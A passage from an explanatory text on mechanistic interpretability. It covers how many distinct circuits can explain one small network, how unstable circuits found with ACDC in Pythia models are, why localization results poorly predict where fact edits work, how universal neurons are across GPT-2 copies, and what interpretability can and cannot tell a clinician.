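So far we have assumed that each task has one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

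The researchers tried every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted each circuit, giving more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for neurons that behaved like its steps. XOR can be computed as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

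The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models also have to use the same neurons for many tasks, so the number may be lower in them too, but nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to check.

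The huge counts somewhat exaggerate the difficulty. The search counted any difference in nodes or connections as a new circuit, so many of the 85 may be nearly the same. It also tested only whether a circuit could do the task alone, not whether the network would fail at the task without it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria could help, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

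Two explanations can make the same predictions on the test prompts and different ones elsewhere, so uniqueness matters even if the goal is only to predict and control the model. Suppose the test patients with high blood pressure are the same ones who have headaches. A circuit that detects preeclampsia from pregnancy and blood pressure will give the same answers as one that uses pregnancy and headache. Researchers can tell them apart only by adding patients who have one sign without the other.

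Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They had the models copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the same five words again, and the model had to predict the target. The words were all rare, all common, or somewhere in between, depending on the version of the task.

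The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of four frequency ranges and a mixed control, using new random words each time. This produced 75 circuits, whose edges connect whole heads and MLP layers. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same range. Circuits for different ranges overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same range, and this small difference could have been mistaken for evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

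The circuits nevertheless worked almost as well on words from the other ranges as on words from their own, averaging 86% and 88% accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. But transfer was uneven in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones, while circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges.

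To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue and using a memorised answer after the other. In the six models where ablation had already shown that the rules used different parts of the model, the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

A researcher who found different circuits for cardiology and oncology would therefore need to test each circuit on the other subject before claiming that the model handles them differently. Repeating the search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs would also help. These results don't show how much circuits made of individual neurons would vary, although Li and Subramani's two scoring methods picked sets of neurons that overlapped by only 16%.

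### Finding a fact and changing it

Even a correct account of where a model uses a fact may not show where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues used patching to find the layers that mattered most when GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled a fact. They also edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a new answer. The patching results barely helped predict which layer would be best to edit.

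Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override what another contributes. Suppose an early layer leads the model to favour drug A over drug B by 2.0 logits. An edit to a much later layer that adds 3.0 to drug B's logit will change the answer, even if that layer originally had nothing to do with the fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the fact was stored, and a failed edit doesn't prove that the patching result was wrong.

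Dai and colleagues found in 2022 that suppressing or amplifying particular MLP neurons in BERT changed the probability of the right answer, and proposed that these "knowledge neurons" express particular facts. Niu and colleagues replied in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024) that the same methods also find neurons for grammatical patterns, such as choosing between "this" and "these". They found that edited facts often failed to carry over to reworded or reversed statements, and argued that the neurons contain patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge.

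The disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge", but it suggests a practical test for medicine. If an edit makes a model say that a drug treats asthma instead of diabetes, researchers should also try prompts that ask which drugs treat asthma, use the drug's brand name, or describe a patient who takes it. If only the original sentence changes, the edited neurons probably affect a phrase rather than a general fact about the drug.

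### Other copies and larger models

A circuit describes one trained model. To find out how much a separately trained model would have in common with it, Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of four others whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. From each of these correlations, they subtracted the best correlation they could get after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the four models, was above 0.5.

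By this measure, only about 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium (1,253 of 98,304) were universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled threshold for calling a neuron universal. Universal neurons were usually inactive, with occasional large activations, and most had a clear meaning. The medicine neuron is universal, which makes it an unusually favourable case.

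The models may have learned the same things despite the low percentages. If one model represents a concept with a single neuron and another spreads it over five, this comparison would miss the match. Even when two neurons are active on the same text, they can get their input from different heads. Yao and colleagues' copies of Pythia-410M learned the same rule for choosing between singular and plural verbs, but often relied on different heads to apply it.

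Researchers hope that circuits will also carry over from small models to large ones. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain that this depends on the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar features and circuits appear in different models. Some evidence supports the hypothesis for the overall method a model uses. According to Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits for two simple tasks in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the algorithms stayed stable while individual components changed. Naganna and colleagues saw similar trends in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

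These tasks are much simpler than medicine, and all the models could do them. A small model's circuit can't explain an ability the model lacks, and GPT-2 may have nothing like the diagnosis step in Claude. Where both models have an ability, the small model's circuit could suggest what to test, but researchers would have to find the parts again in the larger model and repeat the ablations.

### A warning from a gene-expression model

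A biology study shows how misleading a plausible label can be. Geneformer is a transformer that processes gene activity in a cell instead of words. Some researchers have taken its attention from one gene to another as a sign that the first regulates the second. In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well they matched TRRUST, a database of known gene regulation, and then removed some of them.

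The test was to predict which genes would change their activity after researchers suppressed another gene in real cells. The score is AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5:

| Heads removed | AUROC | Significant drop? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | – |
| 20 that best matched known regulation | 0.703 | No |
| 50 that best matched known regulation | 0.701 | No |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 | Yes |

The heads that looked most like gene regulation therefore mattered no more than random ones, and apparently less. This comparison is weak evidence, because even the significant drop was only 0.007.

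Another, simpler explanation may be that Kendiukhov took all the scores from layer 13, in which case removing heads in later layers could not have affected them. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, and removing every head in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704. Known regulation matches later layers best, so a random set of heads would contain more of the early heads whose removal could change the score.

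Kendiukhov also measured how well attention in scGPT, another gene-expression model, matched known gene regulation. Removing the 20 best-matching attention heads lowered the score about as much as removing 20 random ones, given how much the results varied between random sets.

In another comparison, which is harder to dismiss, ranking genes by how much their activity varies gave an AUROC of 0.88 on the prediction task, far better than the attention scores. Adding attention to basic facts about each gene barely improved the predictions. The attention did recover some known regulation, so the labels had some meaning, but they predicted the effects of suppressing a gene poorly.

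If an attention head in a language model links "metformin" to "diabetes", the link agrees with medical textbooks, but that agreement alone doesn't show that the model needs the head to answer questions about either.

### What a clinician would still need to know

Circuit tests don't measure whether a model's answers are right, which is what matters most to a doctor deciding whether to rely on the model. Faithfulness measures only how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. If a model recommends aspirin for a child with flu, which doctors avoid because of the risk of Reye's syndrome, a circuit that reproduces the recommendation perfectly will get a perfect score, and someone with medical knowledge will still have to recognise that the advice is dangerous.

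A circuit for one set of cases also cannot show that the model is safe on others. The agreement circuit in Pythia lost half its sufficiency when the researchers added the word "often", and a real patient's notes differ far more than that from a textbook case. The model may also reach answers by other routes that the researchers' prompts never activated.

Testing the model's answers directly gives a more useful, though limited, guarantee. If a model makes no dangerous errors on 300 independent cases, its true error rate on cases of that kind is probably below about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound doesn't apply to a different hospital, a rarer disease or a differently worded question.

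A circuit could still help people decide which cases to test. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit averages a signal over a list, which led them to predict correctly that the full model would make mistakes on long lists. If a medical circuit also averaged over a patient's symptoms, researchers could add a long series of normal test results to the notes and check whether the model missed the one alarming symptom.
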